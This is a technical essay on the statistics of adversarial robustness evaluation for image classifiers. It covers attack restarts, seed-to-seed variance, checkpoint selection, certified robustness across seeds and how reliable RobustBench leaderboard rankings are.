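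For the three networks whose scores varied, the sampling error is 25 to 60 times the spread between seeds. On ImageNet, where one image in 5,000 is 0.02 points, the published figures would result from two runs with 1,265 images still classified correctly under attack and two with 1,266. Four runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the true value could be nearly four times the measured one. For the first network, that would be only 0.06 points.

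Software versions can matter more than the seed. When Croce and colleagues extended RobustBench to ImageNet, the same network's clean accuracy on the 5,000 images differed by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, between versions of PyTorch, which runs the network, and torchvision, which prepares the images. They suspect the versions resize images slightly differently, and they fixed one version of each library for the benchmark. They expect no effect on the ranking, which is reasonable as long as every network runs under the same versions. If a team compares its own result with a published one, the shift may affect only one of the two scores.

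Two implementations of the same attack can differ far more. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result any tested attack achieved, over a range of limits on how much the image could change. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

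Randomized defenses vary more between runs. Croce and Hein tested several of them five times each. Two versions of a defense by Yang and colleagues had standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.82 points on 1,000 images, while the largest value for any defense on the full test set was 0.20. Much of that gap comes from the number of images. If chance outcomes are independent across images, a standard deviation of 0.85 points on 1,000 images corresponds to about 0.27 on 10,000. The first Yang network scored 26.3%, with a sampling error of 1.4 points. When two defenses are compared on the same images, part of that sampling error cancels, but the variation from the network's own randomness does not.

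### A stable score can still be too high

The first network in the table has a spread of 0.016 points between seeds, or 1.6 images. If *p* is the chance that a single run breaks a given image, that image adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of survivors. Ten images that each break in half of runs would account for the whole spread, and so would about 130 images that each break in 2% of runs. A single run would overstate robust accuracy by about five images in the first case and by about 127 images, or 1.3 points, in the second. An evaluator can't tell from the spread which case applies, because it is the same in both.

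Each restart begins at a fresh random point, so the runs on an image are independent and the image survives *R* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*R*. Averaging over all images gives the expected score:

expected robust accuracy after R runs = mean of (1 − pᵢ)^R

where pᵢ is the chance for image *i*. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images consists of four groups:

| Images | Chance that one run breaks the image | Survivors after 1 run | After 10 runs | After 100 runs |
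|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 3,700 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 98 | 82 | 13 |
| Expected robust accuracy | | 61.98% | 60.82% | 60.13% |
| Standard deviation (points) | | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Repeating the single-run test with many seeds would give a robust accuracy of about 61.98 ± 0.07%, although the true value is at most 60%. Ten runs break nearly all of the 200 images that a single run breaks about half the time. The 100 harder images need far more runs and account for nearly all of the error that remains after ten.

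It takes about 3/*p* runs to break an image with 95% probability, where *p* is the chance that a single run breaks it. An image with a 50% chance of breaking per run takes 5 runs, one with a 2% chance takes 149, and one with a 0.1% chance takes about 3,000. By the same rule, an image that has survived 100 runs could still have up to about a 3% chance of breaking in the next one.

### When to stop adding restarts

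An evaluator doesn't know the chances pᵢ, but the results contain a clue. Suppose all *R* runs cover every image, including those that have already broken. For an image with chance *p*, the probability of breaking in exactly one run is *Rp*(1 − *p*)^(*R* − 1). The probability that the latest run is the first to break it is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*R* − 1), which is smaller by a factor of *R*. If *N*₁ is the number of images that broke exactly once, adding up over all images gives

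expected number of images added by the latest restart = expected N₁ / R

The same result follows from symmetry. If an image broke in only one of *R* equivalent runs, that run is equally likely to be any of them, so on average the latest run accounts for 1/*R* of such images. Statisticians use the same reasoning, known as the Good-Turing estimate, to judge how many species a survey has missed.

In the example, about 19 images break exactly once in ten runs, so the tenth run added about 1.9 images. Counting the images that the tenth run was the first to break estimates the same quantity, but with a standard deviation of 1.4 images instead of 0.4.

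Restarts also have diminishing returns, because the images that break easily drop out first. On average, each new run adds fewer images than the one before, and *R* more runs add at most *N*₁ images in total. In the example, going from ten runs to twenty would break at most 19 more images on average (the formula gives 15), while the sampling error of the score is 49 images. Once *N*₁ is small compared with the sampling error, or with the lead a paper claims, doubling the restarts is unlikely to change the conclusion.

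The guide covers only the next doubling of the number of runs. In the example, 82 breakable images remain after ten runs, which is four times *N*₁. The gap would be larger if 500 images each broke in only one run out of 10,000. After ten runs, *N*₁ would probably be 0 or 1, but the score would be 5 points too high.

AutoAttack doesn't provide this count because its attacks skip images that are already broken. No image can break twice, so one that would break in every run looks the same as one that broke by luck. Many PGD programs that stop at the first success have the same limitation. Attacking each image until its second success would fix this. In the example with ten runs, that takes only about 6% more runs than stopping at the first success, because most breakable images break again immediately. AutoAttack's four parts are different attacks, so one "run" in the formula would have to be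 the whole sequence with a new seed.

### Defenses that fell only to many restarts

The best evidence for very small chances of success comes from tests of two defenses that need little compute. Logit squeezing trains a network to keep its output scores small, and clean logit pairing trains it to give similar scores to different images. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested both on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The default attack took 40 steps of size 2.55, and a tuned one took 200 steps of size 50.

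| Training method | Default attack, 1 run | Tuned attack, 1 run | Tuned attack, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Adversarial training, in the third row, means training on adversarial examples. Its score fell by 4.7 points between one tuned run and 10,000. Logit squeezing lost 34 points over the same restarts, so for about a third of the images, each run had a small but nonzero chance of success. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images for the network with clean logit pairing. On some images, only a few starts reached a loss of 2.3. At that loss, the correct class has a probability of 10%, and with ten classes any higher loss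 guarantees a wrong answer. Their plots of the loss around an image show many separate peaks, which is why the result depended so much on the starting point.

The restarts changed rankings too. After one tuned run, adversarial training scored 1.1 points higher with adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its altered copy, than without it. After 10,000 runs, it scored 2.3 points lower with the pairing. On 1,000 images, the 1.1-point lead is significant only if the two networks' results differ on at most 31 images, and the 2.3-point lead only if they differ on at most 137, so neither lead settles which method is better. The same paper has a clearer comparison on CIFAR-10, where logit squeezing scored 7.0% and adversarial training 7.6% after one tuned run, but 1.7% and 6.7% after 100 runs.

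Restarts matter much less on some adversarially trained networks. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, proposed reusing adversarial examples from earlier stages of training and checked one of their CIFAR-10 networks with 40-step PGD:

| Runs per image | Robust accuracy | Additional images broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.23% | |
| 5 | 51.94% | 29 |
| 10 | 51.86% | 8 |
| 20 | 51.82% | 4 |

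If the gain kept halving each time the number of restarts doubled, all further restarts together would break only about four more images. Raising the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 broke only 13 more. Mahdi and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was nearly as strong as it could get.

Some evaluators still use few restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured robust accuracy with 20 steps and three restarts, and reported it to four decimal places, a resolution of one image in 10,000. Three restarts were enough for its undefended network, because robust accuracy was already zero and more restarts could not have lowered it.

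### When every restart makes the same mistake

A flat curve like the one for MemLoss shows that more of the same attack won't help, but another attack may still find adversarial examples. Mahdi and colleagues tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with both five-restart PGD and AutoAttack:

| Training method | PGD, 5 restarts | AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97% | 49.79% | 3.18 |
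| MART | 52.71% | 47.22% | 5.49 |
| MemLoss with HAT | 52.22% | 49.24% | 2.98 |
| TRADES | 51.72% | 48.84% | 2.88 |
| HAT | 49.93% | 47.41% | 2.52 |
| Standard adversarial training | 48.17% | 45.83% | 2.34 |

MART, which like TRADES and HAT is an established variant of adversarial training, ranked second under PGD and fifth under AutoAttack. The restart curve came from a separately trained network, on which going from five runs to twenty lowered the score by only 0.12 points. More restarts are therefore very unlikely to have closed gaps of 2 to 5 points.

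Croce and Hein tested more directly what restarts miss by comparing five untargeted runs of Auto-PGD from random points with nine targeted runs, each toward a different wrong class. Both versions used the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the 24 CIFAR-10 networks with the standard perturbation limit of 8/255, the median gap was 2.75 points and the largest was 12.48.

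The targeted version had nine runs instead of five, but the four extra runs are unlikely to explain most of the difference, because going from five random restarts to ten lowered the MemLoss score by only 0.08 points. A more likely reason is that an untargeted attack tends to move toward the same wrong class from every starting point, while setting a target directs it toward the other classes.

Choosing between random restarts and multiple targets changed the order of the defenses. With five random restarts, a network by Kim and Wang scored 48.41%, ahead of the one from Mądry's group at 46.03%. With nine targets, Kim and Wang's network fell behind, scoring 35.93% to the other's 44.28%. On MNIST, though, random restarts lowered accuracy more than targets did on six of nine networks.

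Enough computation can make up for an inefficient search. Qin and colleagues' original paper reported 52.81% robust accuracy for their network, using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images. The PGD variant took 36,000 gradient steps for each image that survived, while AutoAttack took 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

The number of steps in each run can matter more than the number of runs. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained vision networks on 994 ImageNet images, first with 10 PGD steps per run and then with 200. Both tests used five restarts at each of two step sizes. On ViT-B/16, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4%. On DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 percentage points.

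Their smaller step size was a tenth of the permitted radius, so ten steps cover only one radius. More starting points can't fully compensate for runs that end before they have raised the loss very far. Across the 42 networks, robust accuracy under the short attack had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the later drop, so a high score didn't predict whether it would last. These networks are harder to evaluate than the one from Mahdi and colleagues, where 25 times as many steps hardly changed the result.

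AutoAttack has one automatic check for such failures. Square Attack should normally add little to the three gradient-based attacks that run before it. But on the network by Xiao and colleagues, which 30 runs of Square Attack brought down to 7.40%, a single run lowered the score by more than 10 points. Because of this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score from the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points, or 20 images in 10,000. When they introduced the warning, Xiao's network was the only leaderboard entry to trigger it.

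The warning is a good reason to add restarts or design a special attack, but the absence of a warning proves little, since Square Attack can fail on the same images as the other attacks. Square Attack is also run only once, so it too may miss images on which attacks succeed only occasionally.

### Comparing two attacks on one network

Papers on new attacks often report differences even smaller than those between defenses. On the public leaderboard for attacks on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, Croce and colleagues found the best attack 0.03 points (three images) ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points (four images) ahead of the third.

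On this network and these 10,000 images, the gaps are exact counts without sampling error, and the lower score is the better upper bound.

A lead of three images does not establish that the winning method is better, because it could easily vanish on a second run. If the method's score varied between seeds as much as AutoAttack's did on the first network in the table of seeds, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 images. The lead is even weaker evidence about other networks, and Croce and colleagues warn that researchers have tested attacks on this network so often that some attacks may fit its peculiarities.

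For a general claim about attacks, the sample size is the number of networks tested, and adding more images of the same kind can't make up for having too few networks. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better on 32. If it did worse on the other 11, the same coin-toss calculation as in McNemar's test gives *z* = 21/√43 = 3.2, which would be strong evidence if the networks were independent. Many of them share a design or a training method, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

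The attacks also need equal budgets. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks restart internally or search for good settings, which gives them extra attempts that a table of results may not show. Their benchmark counts every forward and backward pass through the network and gives each attack the same total.

An attack that loses such a comparison can still be worth running. On the weaker of two networks by Wang and Zhang, FAB alone left 29.10% of images unbroken and targeted Auto-PGD left 29.73%. The four attacks in AutoAttack together left 26.93%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

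### Dividing compute between images and restarts

With a fixed amount of computing time, using more restarts per image means testing fewer images. In the four-group example, suppose an evaluator has time for 100,000 runs, each on one image. The last column combines the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Plan | Overestimation (points) | Sampling error (points) | Combined error (points) |
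|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, 10 runs each | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 images, 20 runs each | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 images, 100 runs each | 0.13 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 images, 1 run each, then 100 more on 900 random survivors | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Spreading the runs evenly over the full test set works about as well as using half the images with twice the restarts. Concentrating them on 1,000 images works much worse. The last plan works best. It applies prediction-powered inference, with a single run as the low-compute attack.

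The best balance between images and restarts depends on the network. For one like the MemLoss network, where restarts 6 to 20 lowered the score by only 0.12 points, extra images help more than extra restarts until the test set runs out. For logit squeezing, no number of images would have made up for running the attack only once. A small pilot can show which case applies by running 20 restarts on a few hundred images and counting the images that break in exactly one restart.

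Ranking on a fixed test set is simpler because every image is already in use, so any remaining compute should go to the attack, with the same amount for each network. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, allocate compute by repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that break the most new images per additional step. They prove that adding attacks to a collection has diminishing returns, just as adding restarts does. On the network used to build the collection, their rule therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest success rate possible with the same total number of steps.

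Liu and colleagues built one collection of attacks for each of two threat models and applied both unchanged to 45 leading RobustBench networks, running each attack only once per image. For 44 of the networks, the measured robust accuracy was as low as or lower than existing collections had found, and for 29 it was lower than any previously known value. On these networks, varying the attacks therefore helped more than repeating them, although two attacks with different losses can still both miss an image that only a lucky random start would break.

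Evaluators can also stop runs early when they won't succeed. When an image is robust, PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a point it has already visited, then repeats the same loop until its steps run out. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to detect the loop and end the run. On several ImageNet networks, this often cut the number of steps by a factor of ten, so the same amount of computation could cover ten times as many restarts or images.

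With a large pool of networks, the evaluator must also decide which ones to run the long attack on. For Huang and colleagues, going from 10 steps to 200 raised GPU time from 2.15 to 41.03 hours, so they looked for a warning sign in the short runs. The measure they found is how much further PGD lowers the correct class's lead than a single large step does, relative to the drop that the gradient predicts. Of the 42 networks, 17 lost at least 20 points under the long attack, including all 11 with the highest values on this measure. Picking 11 networks by their survival rate under the short attack found only five of the 17, about as many as a random choice would.

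## Does retraining the same defense move its score more than the claimed gain?

A robust-accuracy score can support a claim about one trained network or a broader claim about the method that produced it. A simple model of the score separates the two:

score = method average + seed effect + image effect

The method average is the average robust accuracy of all the networks the method could produce. The seed effect is the difference between that average and the robust accuracy a given network would have on an unlimited supply of images. The image effect is the sampling error from testing that network on a limited number of images.

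### Published spreads between training runs

Few papers report AutoAttack scores for retrained networks, and those that do mostly use three training seeds. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives such scores for networks trained against two-step and ten-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives them for RS-FGSM, N-FGSM and its own lᵖ-FGSM, three methods that save time by training on one-step attacks. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) lists five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with few training images for some classes, but the scores come from PGD.

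| Dataset | Training method | Attack in the test | Networks | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two-step | AutoAttack | 3 | 42.97% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | lᵖ-FGSM | AutoAttack | 3 | 42.43% | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | AutoAttack | 3 | 41.65% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | AutoAttack | 3 | 35.77% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten-step | AutoAttack | 3 | 23.78% | 0.08 |
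| CIFAR-100, uneven classes | Self-distillation | PGD | 5 | 22.31% | 0.15 |

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, using a version of AutoAttack that changes only a few pixels.

With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, also trained three CIFAR-10 networks with the two-step method. Under PGD with ten restarts, the networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, about a ninth of the AutoAttack figure in the table. A standard deviation of 0.3 points is a reasonable middle estimate for planning.

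The ± in a robustness paper doesn't always show how much scores vary with retraining. Talluri used five seeds to vary the data subsample or the attack's starting points, but kept the same ten networks.

These spreads can explain some of the claimed gains. lᵖ-FGSM beat N-FGSM by 0.78 points. A t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviations, gives *p* ≈ 0.14 with three networks per method. The method of Lin and colleagues raised N-FGSM's score from 47.91% to 48.31% (*p* ≈ 0.13). Three runs are too few to establish that gain of 0.4 points, although Lin and colleagues wrote that their approach consistently outperformed the baselines.

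Their main gain is too large to need such a test. One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy drops to almost zero within a few training updates. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 12/255, all three RS-FGSM networks scored 0%. Adding the new method raised the average to 32.17%, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

Collapse can also depend on the seed. In the same experiment, a method called MultiGrad averaged 9.95% with a standard deviation of 16.97 points, which is consistent with one network scoring near 30% and two near zero. Anyone who trained MultiGrad only once could have reported either result.

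### How many networks per method

Suppose a team trains *k* networks with each of two methods, and the scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*k*). For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference δ must again be 2.80 standard errors, which gives

k ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

With σ = 0.3 points and δ = 0.5 points, *k* is 5.65, so the team needs six networks per method.

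| Standard deviation between seeds | Gain of 0.25 points | Gain of 0.5 points | Gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 points | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.6 points | 91 | 23 | 6 |

The table assumes that the team already knows σ. If it has to estimate σ from the same runs, six networks per method give a power of only about 74%, and it takes seven to reach 80%. With the usual three networks per method, the team can reliably detect gains of about 0.9 points or more. With one network per method, it can't estimate σ and has to use an estimate from other work.

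The main obstacle to retraining a defense several times is the compute it takes. Bartoldson and colleagues report that each update takes nine times as much compute when training against a ten-step attack as in ordinary training. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and they give one AutoAttack score for it. They trained hundreds of networks, but to learn how robustness depends on network size and training data, not how much it varies between repeated runs. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), a paper on language models, states more explicitly, under error bars in its conference checklist, that the experiments, and the evaluations in particular, take too much compute to run several times.

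The borrowed value of 0.3 points can still help judge leaderboard gains. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a change to the network design had earlier raised the best CIFAR-10 score from 70.69% to 71.07%. If the borrowed value holds, two networks trained by the same method would differ by at least those 0.38 points about 37% of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues then raised the score to 73.71%, a gain of more than six standard errors. Retraining is very unlikely to explain that gain unless large networks vary much more than the smaller ones in the table of spreads.

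### Does a lucky seed stay lucky on new images?

A network that beats others trained by the same method may be more accurate in general, or it may just happen to suit the test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, studied this for ordinary accuracy by training 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the seed. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best network beat the worst by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

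The reason is that retrained networks make their errors almost independently from image to image. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Under independence, the standard deviation between seeds on a test set of *n* images is

√( sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ) / n

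where εᵢ is the share of networks that get image *i* wrong. The formula predicts 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Only the excess reflects real differences between the networks. Jordan estimates that on unlimited images their accuracy would vary by just 0.033 points.

The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy. Two networks trained by the same method disagree on image *i* with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so if they disagree on a share *d* of the *n* test images, luck on individual images contributes √(*d*/(2*n*)) to the standard deviation of the score. At 10% disagreement on 10,000 images, that is 0.22 points. If the measured standard deviation is 0.3 points, the seed effect is √(0.3² − 0.22²) = 0.2 points, and luck on individual images would account for more than half of the variance. To find the actual proportion, a team would have to publish per-image results for several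 retrained networks.

The random seed may affect adversarial training more than ordinary training. Jordan found real differences between networks after short training, with a spread of 0.52 points on unlimited test images after four passes through the data instead of 64. Real differences also appeared when the test images differed from the training images. ImageNet networks varied by 0.034 points on the usual validation images but by 0.257 points on a set of sketches. Lin and colleagues trained for 30 passes, and MultiGrad's collapse in some of their runs is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images.

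### Adding the sampling error

The six networks per method are enough for a claim about average scores on these 10,000 images. A claim about untested images also has to allow for images that consistently favor one method. Suppose a share *p* of one method's networks and a share *q* of the other's withstand the attack on a given image. Two networks from different methods disagree on it with probability

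p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Averaging over retrained networks shrinks the first two terms on the right but not the last. If two networks from the same method disagree on 10% of images and two from different methods disagree on 12%, the last term averages 2%. As the number of networks per method grows, the error from the choice of images would fall from √(0.12/10,000) = 0.35 points toward a limit of √(0.02/10,000) = 0.14 points.

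When this error is included, training six networks per method gives about a 61% chance of detecting a real gain of half a point. Raising that chance to 80% takes 16 networks per method.

### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Le and Cao (2026) found much larger seed effects in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. They stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. They then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove that no permitted change to the image would alter the network's answer. They repeated this for several limits on the size of the change, always using the first 100 test images.

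| Dataset | Limit on the change | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The ordinary accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points. The last column shows whether the networks with the most certified images among the first 50 also had the most among the other 50. On MNIST they did, unlike the lucky seeds in Jordan's study. If chance alone decided each image independently, the standard deviation over 100 images would be at most 5 points, so most of the MNIST spread must come from real differences between the networks.

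Because the correlations are weaker on the Mars images, Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage there. But with ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Halves of 50 images also add so much noise that even a sizable seed effect would produce only a moderate correlation.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gains in those papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all below the highest standard deviations on both datasets. But the other five standard deviations for the Mars images were between 4.9 and 6.3 points, smaller than several of the gains. The networks also differ, because Le and Cao used ordinary training and the surveyed papers propose ways to improve certified robustness. Their result is a good reason to measure the spread between seeds for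 those methods, but it doesn't show how large that spread is.

These scores probably vary so much more than AutoAttack scores partly because ordinary training rewards correct answers on unaltered images, so nothing pushes the networks toward the same level of robustness. Adversarial training directly rewards resistance to image changes, usually up to the same size limit as in the test.

The certified share also falls steeply around the MNIST limits, from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At that slope, a seed that shifts the size of change a network can withstand by 0.001, or about a seventh, shifts the score by about 30 points. An image counts as certified only if the verifier finishes its proof in time, so two equally robust networks can get different scores if one is harder to analyze.

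### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images

In adversarial training, the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) can matter more than the method. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% partway through training and fell to 48.6% by the end. The TRADES method's published score of 56.6% depended on an early checkpoint. Standard adversarial training reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack when Rice and colleagues picked its best checkpoint in the same way, so the apparent advantage of TRADES disappeared.

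Stopping early is a legitimate part of a training method, but choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images adds luck to that score. Over the last five epochs (passes through the training data), robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 run varied with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The highest of *k* equally good checkpoints with independent scores exceeds their average by a predictable amount:

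| Checkpoints compared | Best score above the average (points) | Part lost on new images if luck is half the variance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, so picking the best of 20 probably inflates the score less than picking the best of 20 independent networks would. In a run with additional unlabeled images, the scores varied by 4.3 points from epoch to epoch. Chance variation with 10,000 test images is far smaller, so the best checkpoint in that run was probably much more robust than most of the others.

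Choosing the checkpoint on a held-out validation set avoids the inflation, and the chosen checkpoint scores nearly as well. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and picked the checkpoint that did best on them. It scored 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. A thousand images are too few to separate checkpoints half a point apart, but more than enough to detect a decline of 8 points.

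*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) says that adversarial training by default uses a validation set to decide when to stop. It found that the choice of checkpoint matters less with 20 million generated training images, because the best checkpoint then comes at the end of training. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both the final checkpoint and the one that did best against ten-step PGD, so readers can see how much choosing the checkpoint adds. Lin and colleagues reported only the final network.

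Tuning hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, creates the same problem. Suppose a team trains one network with each of 20 equally good settings and keeps the network with the highest test score. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points, that network will score about 0.56 points above the average, even though its settings are no better than the others. A rival method run once with its default settings gets no such advantage. The team can remove this advantage by choosing the setting on held-out images, then training new networks with fresh seeds and reporting their average test score.

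## What do robustness leaderboards report about uncertainty, and how many of their ranks hold?

RobustBench gives each network one row, with its ordinary accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy. The best known figure is the lowest robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack or any other recorded attack, and it determines the rank. Other columns show the architecture, the publication venue, any extra training data and a flag for AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable. In the April 2026 copy, the CIFAR-10 table for changes of up to 8/255 has 99 entries and no column for a standard error, an interval or the number of training runs.

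The leaderboard reports robust accuracy to two decimals. On 10,000 images, 0.01 percentage points is one image, so the score is an exact count of the images that withstood the attack, but near the top of the table the 95% interval extends about 90 images either way. The software also prints two decimals for smaller tests. In a tutorial by Croce and colleagues, two of AutoAttack's four attacks run on 50 images and return a robust accuracy of 52.00%, although the standard error on 50 images is 7 points. The same network scores 59.53% on the leaderboard.

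Networks with exactly tied scores get separate ranks. Two networks share a best known score of 64.20%, two share 57.14% and two share 57.09%. The website lists each pair in alphabetical order by first author (Kang before Rebuffi, Gowal before Sehwag and Cui before Rade). The software repository of Croce and colleagues lists all three pairs in the reverse order.

For 83 of the 99 networks, the best known score equals the AutoAttack score. The table doesn't show whether other attacks on these networks failed or were never tried. Its notes don't mention the attack collections of Liu and colleagues, although these produced the lowest robust accuracy yet on 29 of 45 leading networks. The reliability flag is "Unknown" for 32 entries, nearly all in the lower half of the table.

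Another attack has lowered the scores of the other 16 networks. For 11 of them, the drop was only 0.01 to 0.13 points and came from a longer attack run by the group that built the network. Running this extra attack can lower a network's rank. Under AutoAttack, a network by Gowal's group scores 62.80% and one by Sehwag's group scores 62.79%. Gowal's group also ran a second attack, which lowered their score to 62.76%, so their network ranks 23rd and Sehwag's 22nd. The table lists no such attack on Sehwag's network.

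Earlier collections of results had larger problems than missing error bars. According to Croce and colleagues, RobustML relied on volunteers to attack the listed defenses, and too few did. The RayS leaderboard used an attack based only on the predicted class, and its scores tended to be too high. DEEPSEC reported the average over several attacks instead of the worst case.

CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that collects results from other benchmarks, ranks three networks. The top two score 71.1% and 70.7%, but the page gives no intervals and omits the higher-scoring networks of 2024. Leaderboards elsewhere in machine learning sometimes report intervals. evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a guide to a software package for comparing models, shows how to plot each model's rating with a 95% interval computed from 1,000 resamplings of the results.

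### Ranks 4 and 5

The top 20 networks on the CIFAR-10 table range from 73.71% to 63.35% in robust accuracy. Of the 19 gaps between neighbors, 10 are under half a percentage point and 17 are under one point. Scores are even closer further down the table, where ranks 40 to 50 span 0.72 points. Over the whole table, 66 of the 98 gaps are under half a point.

Peng 2023 ranks fourth with 71.07% and Wang 2023 fifth with 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. By McNemar's test, that lead is significant only if the two networks disagree on at most about 375 images, or 3.75% of the test set. For example, it would be just significant if Peng 2023 alone were correct on 206 images and Wang 2023 alone on 168.

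The leaderboard doesn't give the number of discordant images. The two networks are of similar size, and both trained on 50 million synthetic images, so they may agree more often than most pairs. But 3.75% is less than 5%, the lowest possible average for the 17 defenses of Schwinn and colleagues, and about a third of the 12% suggested by the scores of eleven defenses on 512 images.

| Disagreement rate | *p* for a lead of 38 images | 95% interval for the lead (points) | Images needed for 80% power |
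|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 20,400 |
| 5% | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.82 | 27,200 |
| 12% | 0.27 | −0.30 to 1.06 | 65,200 |

Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an earlier copy of the table in which these two networks rank first and second, so this lead once decided first place.

Ranks 9 and 10 are a cleaner comparison of two training methods, because both networks have the same architecture and were trained with 20 million synthetic images. Cui 2023 leads Wang 2023 by 67.73% to 67.31%, a difference of 42 images. That difference is significant only if the two networks' results differ on fewer than 460 images. As with any comparison that uses one network per method, retraining could also produce a difference of this size.

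### The possible ranks of each network

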